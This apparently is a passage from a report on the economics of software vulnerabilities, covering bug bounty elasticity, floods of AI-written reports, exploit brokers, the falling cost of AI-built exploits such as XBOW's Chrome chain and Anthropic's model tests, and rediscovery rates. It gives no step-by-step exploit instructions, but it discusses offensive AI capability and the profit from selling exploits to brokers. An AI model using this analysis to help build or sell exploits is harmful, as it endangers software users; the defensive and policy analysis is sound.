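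Sridhar and Ng made the first academic estimate of how the number of valid bug reports varies with the size of the bounty. They used HackerOne's private records from August 2014 to January 2020, covering more than 50,000 valid reports, to model how many each programme received per month. Their model included the size of the bounty, the age of the programme, the company's industry and revenue, and how quickly it resolved reports. In the main results, doubling the bounty was associated with about half an extra valid report per month. The median programme received four a month, so the elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2.

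That number is probably too low, as Sridhar and Ng acknowledge, because they had no reliable data on how severe each flaw was. Severe flaws earn more and are harder to find, so leaving severity out makes high rewards look less effective than they are. Sridhar and Ng used instrumental variables, a method for isolating one cause from others, for the number of new programmes and the time taken to resolve reports, but not for the bounty. If companies raise their rewards when they receive fewer reports, the data would show high rewards alongside few reports even if raising rewards brought in more.

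The thesis version of the study, *Hacking for Good*, found the same elasticity as the journal version, which is some reassurance about that estimate, but the two versions disagreed on other points. The thesis found that new programmes took reports away from existing ones, while the journal article found no significant effect. The journal article also found a clear decline in reports as programmes age, which the thesis did not confirm.

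Wang and colleagues had a better test, because Google raised many of its rewards at once in July 2024. The maximum for the most sensitive products rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important ones stayed the same. The researchers compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 confirmed vulnerabilities. The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals.

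| Type of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Average reward before | Average reward after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the most sensitive products | 0.33 | 3.33 | $7,417 | $16,626 | 7.2 (2.2 to 32.4) |
| With an exceptionally good report | 1.50 | 5.66 | $5,064 | $11,567 | 2.2 (0.7 to 9.0) |

The elasticity for all flaws was 0.21, almost the same as on HackerOne. The much higher figure for the most sensitive products is based on about six flaws before the change and 20 after it, which is why its range is so wide. Google's new table also defined its top category differently, so some of the jump may come from how reviewers labelled flaws. The elasticity for flaws rated high or critical in severity was only 0.26. Larger rewards seem to have moved researchers towards Google's most important products without producing a comparable rise in reports of severe flaws overall.

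Google launched a separate programme for its cloud products three months after the increase, which makes the increase's effect even harder to measure. When Wang and colleagues excluded the cloud flaws, the overall rise disappeared, but the rise in the most sensitive products remained. Much of the extra work came from a small group of productive newcomers. Some of them may have moved from other companies' programmes, in which case those programmes lost some of the work that Google gained.

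The two studies are consistent if most people who report flaws do it occasionally, for experience, recognition or the satisfaction of helping, while a few professionals pursue the highest rewards. HackerOne's managers similarly told Sridhar and Ng that beginners care least about the size of the reward and the best researchers care most.

Elasticity, or how strongly the number of reports responds to the reward, matters because a maker that raises its rewards also pays more for reports it would have received anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a maker gets 100 valid reports a year at $1,000 each. If it doubles the reward, it pays an extra $100,000 a year for those same 100 reports, plus $2,000 for each additional report.

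| Elasticity | Valid reports | Total paid | Cost of each extra report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 120 | $240,000 | $7,000 |
| 1 | 200 | $400,000 | $3,000 |
| 2 | 300 | $600,000 | $2,500 |

With an elasticity of 0.2, raising all bounties is an expensive way to get more reports, and cutting them all would lose few reports. Raising bounties only for the hardest or most important targets looks like much better value. By Wang and colleagues' figures, Google paid about $17,600 for each additional flaw in its most sensitive products, which is very little for a company that size.

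Both studies used data from before AI tools did much of the searching. A higher reward could bring only so many more reports from a person, whose time is limited, but a firm running AI agents can rent more computing power as soon as a reward exceeds its costs. The number of reports could therefore respond more strongly to rewards now than it did in 2024, at least until the easy flaws run out.

### How rewards changed in 2026

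Google expanded its bounties during 2025. Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists a new programme for flaws in AI products and new reward categories for Chrome's AI features. In the spring of 2026, Google raised its maximum reward for a Pixel phone to $1.5 million but reduced rewards for many ordinary Chrome and Android reports. It ended some bonuses for attacks on the part of Chrome that displays web pages, and gave lower priority to Linux kernel flaws unless the researcher could prove they were exploitable on Android or a Google device. Google told researchers it was favouring flaws that remained "more challenging for automated AI tooling to find" and would pay extra for reports with a proposed fix.

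In October Google quadrupled the basic reward for memory-corruption flaws in Chrome, from $500 to $2,000. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that some more serious flaws now earn $4,000, and those with the highest impact up to $20,000. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) presents the increase as a partial retreat from the spring changes. The increase suggests that Google had cut rewards too far for at least some flaws it still wanted outsiders to look for.

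Google's open-source bug bounty programme offered between $100 and $31,337 for flaws in projects such as the Go programming language, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). In March, Google complained of a "massive surge in AI-generated reports", according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Some reports gave invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger the flaw, and others described real coding mistakes that no attacker could reach. Google asked for stronger proof and stopped paying for some flaws in less important projects. This wasn't enough, and on 1 October it stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through the programme.

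The suspension is partial. In *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, Markovic (2026) notes that Google will still process earlier reports and may accept some flaws through its cloud programme. Researchers can also still report supply-chain problems, such as ways to tamper with code before it reaches users. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

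Other organisations have tried to filter reports while still accepting them. In July GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, split its bounty into a public and a private programme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). According to Sridhar and Ng, public programmes engage 3.5 times as many people as private ones, which only invited researchers can join, but receive around ten times as many invalid reports. In October Microsoft began marking reports as "Complete" or "Not Complete" across its programmes (Microsoft, 2026). The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely used open-source software, had stopped taking new reports earlier in the year.

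The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that most phones and computers contain, ended their bounty at the start of February 2026. It had paid over $100,000 for about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to The Stack, a technology news site. That is roughly $1,150 each. By 2025 a flood of worthless AI-written reports was taking up the maintainers' time. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, tried other remedies first. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could come back the next day with new accounts. Public shaming helped a little.

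### Too many bad reports and too many good ones

In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reported that curl was no longer getting junk reports, but that the total number of reports had doubled from 2025. Between 15 and 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. When he asked other open-source projects whether they saw the same thing, people from more than two dozen said yes, including some who work on Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. In a later post, *The pressure*, he put the rate of reports at four to five times that of 2024. If the confirmed share stayed where it was in April, curl was receiving four to five times as many reports of real vulnerabilities as in 2024 and paying nothing for them.

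Money may still have mattered. AI models improved a lot over the same months, which is the most likely reason so many other projects saw the change too. But a rise that large with no reward shows that making flaws easier to find can affect the supply of reports far more than any plausible change in a bounty.

Invalid reports and valid ones can both push down the reward, for different reasons. A maker has to check every report, so the cost of finding one valid report depends on how many invalid ones come with it. Let V be what a valid report is worth to the maker, c the cost of checking any report, and s the share of reports that are valid. The highest reward worth paying is then:

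R = V − c/s

The numbers below are assumed. In the last row, a valid report is worth less because the maker's own AI tools would probably have found the flaw soon anyway.

| Situation | V | c | s | Highest reward worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3,000 | $100 | 15% | $2,333 |
| More invalid reports | $3,000 | $100 | 5% | $1,000 |
| Invalid reports take over | $3,000 | $100 | 2% | None |
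| Many more valid reports | $1,500 | $100 | 15% | $833 |

If rewards fall because of junk reports, we learn little about attackers, except that their own searches may be producing junk too. Junk reports hurt defenders, because engineers spend time checking them and can miss real ones. If rewards fall because valid reports are plentiful, vulnerabilities have become easier to find, for attackers as well. Stenberg drew that conclusion, warning that criminals could use the same tools before projects had time to fix everything.

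Yearly totals help to tell the two apart. When Google cut its Android and Chrome rewards, it said it expected to pay more in total in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. A company expecting mainly junk reports would have no reason to say that. Microsoft confirmed more than 2,500 reports in the year it paid $20 million, an average of less than $8,000 each. A year earlier it had paid $17 million for 1,469 eligible reports, or about $11,600 each. The average fell by roughly a third while the number of reports rose by about 70%. Microsoft may have counted "confirmed" and "eligible" reports differently, and researchers may have sent in more minor flaws, but invalid reports alone can't produce this pattern. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft paid $20 million to security researchers in biggest-ever bug bounty payout*, attributes part of the growth to AI tools.

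Google suspended its open-source programme and said the "vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid, but some of those may still have been useful. At curl, about 85% of reports are not vulnerabilities, yet Stenberg calls most of them accurate and useful because many describe ordinary bugs. Google hasn't published a percentage, so nobody outside the company can tell how much worse its reports were than curl's.

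If they were much worse, the money may be part of the reason. Suppose it costs $1 to have an AI system write and send a report, and each report has a 1% chance of earning $1,000. The sender makes an average profit of $9 per report, even though 99 in 100 waste an engineer's time. A project that pays nothing doesn't create this incentive. Raising rewards could then attract bad reports faster than good ones, which neither elasticity study would have detected because both counted only valid reports. A deposit that researchers lose if their report is invalid would remove the profit, but it would also put off beginners and people in poorer countries.

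### Outbidding the brokers

If brokers pay several times more than software makers for flaws, makers or governments could outbid them. In a 2014 speech, Dan Geer, then head of security at In-Q-Tel, an investment fund for US intelligence agencies, suggested that the US government offer ten times any competing bid and publish every flaw it bought. He said this would make sense only if vulnerabilities were scarce. If they were plentiful, the government could keep buying them indefinitely without making software noticeably safer.

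Makers have one advantage over brokers who want an exclusive secret: they don't have to worry that the seller has other customers, because their fix will eventually make the exploit useless to all of them. A generous bounty can also hurt brokers even when the maker doesn't win, because it raises c, the lowest price a seller will accept in the formula given earlier. With the invented figures used there, an exploit worth $2 million to the buyer sold for $1.2 million. A bounty of $1.5 million would raise that price to $1.75 million, and one above $2 million would prevent the sale.

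HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which models the zero-day market, argues against competing on price as a general strategy. Some researchers who sell to governments choose their buyers for reasons other than money. Very large bounties could also tempt developers and testers to quit their jobs to hunt for individual flaws, leaving fewer people to fix what they find. This second objection is stronger now that AI makes flaws cheaper to find and leaves maintainers with more repairs than they can handle.

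There is also little evidence that higher bounties take exploits away from brokers. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the extra top-tier flaws reported to Google would otherwise have gone to a broker, and they knew of no study of how readily researchers switch between the two. Sridhar and Ng estimated that financial companies received about two fewer valid reports a month than other companies, though their abstract describes the estimate as not statistically significant. Some people could be selling these companies' flaws to criminals, but better security at the companies would explain the difference equally well.

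How AI changes the cost of Geer's plan depends on how many serious flaws exist. Suppose a phone's software contains enough flaws for 20 separate exploit chains, new code adds five chains a year, and a buyer pays $5 million for each. Buying them all would cost $100 million, followed by $25 million a year, which several technology companies could afford. If there were 2,000 chains, the first round would cost $10 billion, and an attacker would need only one that the buyer had missed. By making flaws cheaper to find, AI could make it feasible to buy them all if there are few, but it could also reveal that there are far more than anyone thought.

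AI-assisted researchers have found dozens of vulnerabilities in curl, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, expected a record number for 2026. Yet all those found in the past few years were of low or medium severity, and the last serious one became public in October 2023. This suggests that minor flaws in curl are plentiful and serious ones scarce, though curl is only one program, and an unusually well-maintained one. If phones and browsers are similar, paying very high prices for complete exploit chains could work, but trying to buy every flaw would not. There is less reason to expect serious flaws to be scarce in the firewalls and website plugins that criminals exploit most cheaply.

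Makers can also run AI models on their own code, which is cheaper than outbidding brokers. Brokers' prices reflect what an exploit is worth to a spy agency, while the maker pays only for searching and checking. Keverenge reports that one of Google's internal AI agents has found more than 500 flaws of a single type in the company's web apps. Even at $1,000 each, buying those from outsiders would have cost more than $500,000. Large bounties make the most sense for exploits that a maker's own tools keep missing, and Google has been moving its money roughly in that direction. Volunteer projects can't afford to run such searches or bid against brokers, so a government that wanted to help them would probably do better to pay for repairs.

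## What AI has done to the cost of finding and exploiting flaws

Exploit prices and bounties are only a rough guide to the cost of finding and exploiting flaws, because they reflect what people will pay. In 2026, AI companies and security firms began publishing some of the costs. The figures vary from about $4 to $40,000, mostly because they describe different products.

### Five stages of the work

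For the image library with the missing size check, the product at each stage would be:

| Stage | What somebody has at that point |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaw | An AI system reports that the size check seems to be missing |
| Validated finding | The maintainers reproduce the problem and confirm that it is a vulnerability |
| Working exploit | A prepared picture runs the attacker's code in a test copy of the app |
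| Full chain | The picture gives the attacker control of a phone with all its protections switched on |
| Operational exploit | The chain works nearly every time, on many phone models, without the owner noticing |

Spy agencies pay brokers for operational exploits. The public results from AI models stop at full chains, and most of them stop earlier.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it also take different abilities, and AI models learned to find flaws first. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was a major advance in developing exploits. Earlier models could find flaws in well-tested software but rarely exploited them successfully.

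### What a validated finding costs

Pesoli and colleagues divide what a search campaign spends by the number of real vulnerabilities it produces. Let G be the total cost of generating candidate reports, K the total cost of checking them, N the number of candidates, and s the share confirmed as vulnerabilities:

Cost per validated finding = (G + K) / (N × s)

If each candidate costs g to generate and c to check, this simplifies to (g + c) / s. Cheaper AI lowers only g, which was about 1% of the cost in the earlier example, where each candidate cost $1 to generate and $100 to check.

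Most of G is the charge for using the model. AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Pesoli and colleagues give Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than Mythos Preview, as $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A hypothetical run that read two million tokens and wrote 100,000 would cost $12.50, and a thousand such runs would cost $12,500.

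Anthropic ran a search of about that size on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, using Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that the search cost at most $417 to $833 per finding if "several dozen" means between 24 and 48. That covers only G. If each finding took an hour to check at $100, and half were real vulnerabilities, the cost per validated finding would be at most about $1,000 to $1,900.

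The best-known result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts ordinary internet connections. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which of the thousand runs would succeed. The $20,000 spent on all the runs overstates the cost of finding this flaw, since it also paid for dozens of other findings.

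For a defender who plans to fix everything, the relevant cost is the total divided by the number of findings, but an attacker who needs a flaw as serious as the worst one found has to pay for the whole search. Even the whole search wouldn't have let an attacker break into an OpenBSD machine, because the most critical flaw Anthropic found only crashes it.

A search of FFmpeg, a library that handles video for many online services, took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. It found several important vulnerabilities and, so far, no false positives. Checking the findings took little work because Anthropic was looking for memory errors, which a standard testing tool detects automatically. No such tool exists for mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, so a human expert has more to do and c is higher.

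Anthropic also hired outside experts to check reports before sending them to maintainers. The experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. But Anthropic sent them the bugs it had already ranked as most severe, so the 89% is not an estimate of s for everything the model suspected.

The Firefox scan gives a better estimate. Over two weeks, Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 of the browser's source files, and Anthropic sent 112 reports to Firefox's maker, Mozilla. The reports included 22 confirmed vulnerabilities (19.6%), 14 of them of high severity, so Mozilla had to read about five reports for each vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues note that all 112 reports described real bugs, so most of the bugs were not security problems.

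Anthropic gave no cost for the Firefox search, so Pesoli and colleagues worked through some assumed values. The table shows the formula applied to their assumptions. Only the numbers of reports and findings are measured.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the search (assumed) | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Time to check each report (assumed) | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Cost of an expert's time (assumed) | $100 an hour | $250 an hour |
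| Cost of checking 112 reports | $5,600 | $56,000 |
| Cost per validated finding, with 22 findings | $482 | $3,455 |
| The same if the AI were free | $255 | $2,545 |

On these assumptions, free AI would save between a quarter and a half of the cost. Mozilla, which had encouraged Anthropic to send its findings in bulk without validating each one, did much of the checking. Attackers have to do their own checking, but they can stop at the first flaw that gets them in instead of sorting all 112 reports.

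### From a flaw to a working exploit

Anthropic next asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the Firefox flaws it had found. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000 in total, produced two working exploits, or about $2,000 each. Both were crude and worked only in a test environment where Anthropic had removed some of the browser's protections, including the sandbox. Anthropic concluded that finding a flaw was about ten times cheaper than exploiting it. By that ratio, finding each flaw would have cost roughly $200, near the bottom of the range Pesoli and colleagues assumed.

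The difference helped defenders, who need to find flaws but rarely need finished exploits, but it didn't last long. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced working exploits 181 times. Assuming those attempts cost ten times as much in total as the earlier ones, each success would have cost about $220. The 181 successes were repeated attacks on a limited set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the code in web pages, so they are not 181 separate ways to take over a computer.

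An attacker who starts from a public flaw doesn't have to search for one. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. It selected 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit those succeeded. One exploit, which gave an ordinary user full control of a machine, took half a day and under $1,000 to build. Anthropic reported a later evaluation in which the model worked from recent security patches. It built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches, and 8 full exploit chains from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

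New flaws in a well-protected target were harder to exploit. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but Linux's layers of protection stopped it from exploiting any of them remotely. A long list of validated findings can therefore contain no usable exploit.

### XBOW's Chrome chain

XBOW, the security firm that won Google's $250,000 award for a Chrome exploit, has published the most useful cost figures for a full chain. It set itself the challenge in January 2026, and its first full chain took two months, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). The chain that won the award took six days, from 2 to 7 August.

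Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, describes how he and XBOW's AI agents built a Chrome exploit. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. XBOW divided the work into parallel searches with narrow goals instead of asking one agent for a complete exploit. The agents read Chrome's source code, tested ideas and developed the parts of the exploit. People chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results and decided which parts to join.

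They also prepared replacements for each part, and had to use one because Google already knew about one of the flaws they were relying on. The finished chain used three flaws. Once a user opened a web page in Chrome on Windows, the chain could run a program outside the browser's protections without any further action from the user. Google confirmed and fixed all three flaws. Dolan-Gavitt estimates from the archived usage logs that the AI charges for the six days were roughly $40,000.

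He writes that before large language models, a chain like this would have taken a team of four about six to nine months, or 24 to 36 person-months. At an assumed $20,000 per person-month for pay and overheads, that comes to $480,000 to $720,000, or two to three times the bounty. At the same rate, six days of one researcher's time cost about $6,000, which brings the total for the awarded chain to about $46,000. That is 90 to 94% less than the estimated cost before large language models.

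The true fall may well be smaller, because the older figure is a recollection by someone whose company sells AI security testing, and other evidence suggests a lower one. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated six to eighteen months of full-time work. At the assumed rate, that would cost $120,000 to $360,000 for one person, which would make the fall 62 to 87%. Some serious Chrome research also didn't need a team. *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug* (Cimpanu, 2025) reports that Google paid a single bug hunter the same sum for a way out of Chrome's sandbox a year before XBOW's chain.

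XBOW's six days also depended on what the company had learned in the previous months, which it has not put a price on. A deliberately high guess is four people for two months plus $100,000 of AI use, which adds $260,000 and brings the total to $306,000. XBOW wouldn't have to pay the extra $260,000 again for its next chain, so $46,000 is a better guide to what an experienced team would now spend on one. The $306,000 total is a better guide to what a team might spend getting to that point.

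Another firm's results suggest that six days was unusually fast. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a chain of five Chrome vulnerabilities that took three months of part-time work, with help from several companies' AI models. Calif had a reliable exploit by the first week of June 2026 and earned $117,000 in Chrome bounties. XBOW started its six-day effort two months later, with a newer model, and had already completed one chain, so the AI can't explain all of the difference.

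Neither firm had to produce an operational exploit. XBOW demonstrated its chain by opening the calculator program, which is enough for Google but not for a spy agency. There are no public figures for how much AI has reduced the cost of making a chain reliable and hard to detect. If that work costs another $200,000 in people's time and AI doesn't reduce it at all, the total would fall from between $680,000 and $920,000 to $246,000, a drop of 64 to 73%. Most of the remaining cost would be that human work.

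### Whether to report or sell

Making an exploit chain cheaper to build changes the choice between claiming a bounty and selling to a broker. Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit in 2024, but documented sales have been for much less, so the table below assumes a sale at $1 million and leaves out the cost of making the exploit operational.

| How the chain was built | Cost | Profit from a $250,000 bounty | Profit from a $1 million sale |
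|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, higher estimate | $720,000 | −$470,000 | $280,000 |
| Before AI, lower estimate | $480,000 | −$230,000 | $520,000 |
| With AI, including the high guess for earlier work | $306,000 | −$56,000 | $694,000 |
| With AI, the awarded chain alone | $46,000 | $204,000 | $954,000 |

In every row, selling earns $750,000 more than reporting, so cheaper production gives somebody who would have sold the exploit no financial reason to report it. But people who would never deal with a broker would have lost money building a Chrome chain for the bounty before AI, and now they can make a good profit. Google should therefore receive more chains even if brokers don't lose any.

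Google's rules may limit how far this goes. Google pays the $250,000 award at most four times a year, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Pesquisadores usam IA para encontrar falhas no Google Chrome* (2026). If 12 teams with equally good chains competed for four awards, each would win about $83,000 on average, well above $46,000. With 24 teams, the average would fall to about $42,000, and building a chain for the award alone would no longer pay. Teams that missed out might still earn something for the individual flaws, as Calif did.

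The bounty also affects broker prices more than it used to. When a chain cost around $600,000 to build, few people would have built one to sell for less, so a $250,000 bounty made no difference. Somebody who can build the same chain for $46,000 still has little reason to accept less than $250,000 from a broker, because Google would pay that much. The lowest price a broker could offer would then have fallen by more than half, while the production cost fell by more than nine-tenths. If so, broker prices will understate how much cheaper Chrome chains have become to build. The bounty doesn't hold up the price for sellers who can't claim it, such as criminals who need to stay anonymous.

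The delay in selling to a broker is another reason to report flaws instead. If XBOW had been selling its first version to a broker, it might have learned only after months of testing that Google already knew about one of the flaws. The broker could then stop paying any remaining instalments, so a researcher who expects others to find the same flaws soon may prefer a smaller payment from Google now.

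### How fast the cost is falling

Xint, a security business that sells AI-powered vulnerability discovery, reports the steepest fall in cost. Its researchers tested publicly available models on one critical flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that was not in the models' training data. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the models could not find the flaw in May 2026, found it for $43 in July, and found it in 13 minutes for $4.24 in September. Eight months earlier, the best model available had run for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it.

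Between July and September the price fell tenfold, halving about every 18 days. Extending that rate into the future would be a mistake, because the series has only two prices for one flaw, and because a model may suddenly become able to recognise a particular kind of flaw. The price of finding that flaw then drops from infinite to a few dollars and has little further to fall. The price of one successful run also has to be adjusted for failed runs. If one run in ten succeeds and each run costs $4.24, a success costs about $42 on average. The $50 price for the OpenBSD bug has the same problem.

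Xint also knew that V8 contained a critical flaw, whereas an attacker starting a search does not. Pesoli and colleagues similarly object that in tests on known flaws, much of the search is over because somebody has already identified the flaw and the part of the program it affects. Costs depend on how much time and money a system needs to find something useful without that guidance.

In SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)*, a page of benchmark results, an AI agent reproduced several Chrome flaws for between about $2 and $18 each. The original bounty for each was $55,000. Comparing these amounts can be misleading as a measure of how much the cost of finding flaws has fallen, because these flaws were already known and the agent only had to trigger them.

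Success rates on repeated tests are a better measure of progress. One Anthropic model produced 2 working exploits for the Firefox flaws, and the next produced 181. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* reports that in a benchmark of 41 known V8 flaws, Mythos Preview reached the highest level of control on 21, with occasional human hints, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on only two. OpenAI's next model caught up quickly. Pedhapati's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that the most capable version of GPT-5.6 Sol, with only limited nudges, could take over the part of a recent version of Chrome that displays web pages. XBOW's awarded chain followed in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted access to it.

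By October, an unreleased Anthropic model had built an exploit that takes full control of a Linux server over the network without a login. Mythos Preview had been unable to build one in April. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) notes that the server has to be running one particular networking feature. The same model built four other exploits, whose value to an attacker varies a good deal. One escapes Chrome's sandbox on a Mac after a single page load. The Windows exploit can only crash a server, and the Android exploit requires the attacker to have the phone in hand.

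Anthropic had also reported 62 Chrome flaws that Google had fixed by late October, all rated high or critical, including 13 sandbox escapes. Google paid $250,000 for one such escape in 2025, but that was an exceptional payment, and not all of the 13 would have earned as much. The reports show how many serious flaws a leading model can now find, but Anthropic didn't say what the work cost.

### How much skill the work still needs

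XBOW's researchers were specialists, and their judgement helped make the six days possible. XBOW's chief executive, Oege de Moor, has said that attackers are moving at the same speed, according to 中央社's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026). The award is weak evidence for that, because most attackers lack XBOW's expertise or months of practice. The claim would be more convincing for a capable state agency than for an ordinary criminal group.

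The need for specialists seems to be shrinking. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. However, the engineers had expert colleagues and a model that few outsiders could use. Anthropic says its October exploits needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". But as The Hacker News points out, Anthropic doesn't say what people did at each step, so outsiders can't work out how much skilled labour AI saved.

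Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, describes in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how he found a flaw in six hours with two free AI models. One of them, a version of Google's Gemini, advised him on where to look, and he settled on a WordPress plugin for managing files, installed on more than 40,000 websites. He didn't understand some of the terms in the instructions he was following. His report passed validation within 24 hours, and the flaw received a CVE number.

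Otto's AI use cost nothing. At $100 an hour, his time would be worth $600, about the same as Anthropic's search cost per finding in OpenBSD. But he deliberately chose an easier target than OpenBSD, which is one of the most carefully checked systems in the world. To use his flaw, an attacker would have to trick a website's administrator into triggering it while logged in. He also didn't build anything close to a full exploit chain.

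One success also can't show how often beginners succeed, and a reporter who found nothing might not have written the article. Still, Otto could hardly have done this without the AI models. He concludes that for many kinds of flaw "the barrier for discovery has disappeared". This is much more plausible for website plugins, which have fewer layers of protection and whose exploits criminals already trade, than for browsers and phones. It goes too far for those, because people without expert help have yet to show that they can build a full exploit chain. Sellers of plugin exploits could therefore lose the advantage of having a rare skill well before makers of phone exploits do.

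## How long a secret vulnerability stays secret

An exploit is more useful the longer its flaw stays secret, so buyers pay for the expected length of secrecy as well as for access. Fixing a flaw can prevent attacks only if an attacker, such as a spy agency or a criminal, already knows about it or would have found it later. So the more often separate searchers find the same flaws, the more defenders gain from searching and the less an attacker's secret is worth.

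In 2017, when people still did most of the searching for vulnerabilities, two studies measured how often different parties independently find the same one. One put the yearly rate at about 6%, and the other found rates as high as 22%.

### RAND's private collection of exploits

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, studied 207 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They gave the group the cover name BUSBY. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so the researchers treated the collection as a stand-in for a spy agency's.

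For 127 of the exploits, the records were good enough for survival analysis, a method from medicine for estimating lifespans when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Here, a flaw "died" when somebody outside the group made it public. Flaws stayed secret for an estimated average of 6.9 years after the group found them (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years), with a median of 5.1 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the product made a statistically significant difference, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect.

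Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders find and disclose 5.76% of a stockpile in a typical year. This figure doesn't match the 6.9-year average life, though people often quote the two together. A steady loss of 5.76% a year would mean an average life of about 17 years. The yearly figure is a median across years that varied a lot, and its stockpile included exploits that the life-expectancy estimate left out. The 6.9 years is the better basis for valuing an exploit because it comes from following each one over time. At a steady rate, that means losing about 13.5% of a stockpile in the first year.

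All the data for RAND's estimate came from one group, which withheld 20 to 30 exploits because of current operations. Those were probably still secret, so leaving them out makes the average life look too short. Two other omissions make it look too long. The estimate excludes exploits that stopped working on new versions because the software's maker had rewritten the code without noticing the flaw. A buyer would count those as losses, and exploit developers told RAND that rewrites end more of their exploits than rediscovery does. RAND also could not detect whether a second spy agency had found the same flaw and kept quiet about it.

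Exploits that the group bought stayed secret for less time than those it made. Of the nine it bought from outsiders, seven became public, after an average of about 1.4 years. The sample is small, but a broker's customers should probably expect an exploit to stay secret for closer to 1.4 years than 6.9, since the broker may sell it to others.

### Why reported flaws have more second finders

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead used public records from four software projects. They gathered 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted how many a second, separate party had found before the fix came out.

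| Product | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These shares are not yearly hazard rates, although people often treat them that way. Herr and colleagues could observe each flaw only until its fix became public, because after that nobody has much reason to report it again. One person connected with OpenSSL told them that this period could be as short as seven days in an open-source project. A flaw fixed in a week counts as having one finder even if ten more people would have found it within the year.

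Most second reports of the Android flaws came soon after the first. Within a month, somebody else had reported 13.9% of the flaws. At that pace the share would have reached 83% in a year, but it levelled off at about 22%. Fixes explain part of the slowdown. The rest is probably because some flaws are much easier to find than others, and several people find the easy ones within weeks. RAND's collection has a weaker version of the same pattern. A quarter of its flaws became public within a year and a half. At a constant hazard rate, that would have taken two years.

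This mixture of easy and hard flaws explains much of the gap between the studies. Reports to software makers include many flaws that ordinary testing tools can find, and Herr and colleagues counted Google's automated testing as a possible second finder. People who build exploits for governments have a reason to look where others don't. One told RAND that the best places to search are the parts of a program "the most annoying" to examine.

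Herr and colleagues reject RAND's low rates, especially the finding that outsiders disclose less than 1% of a stockpile within 90 days. But RAND's figure is a reasonable guide for carefully chosen exploits, while Herr and colleagues' higher rates are a better guide to the flaws that criminals and bounty hunters find. Neither study measured how often two spy agencies hold the same secret vulnerability. Some evidence about a real agency's stockpile came when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Herr and colleagues note that somebody else had already found one of five serious flaws in the leak.

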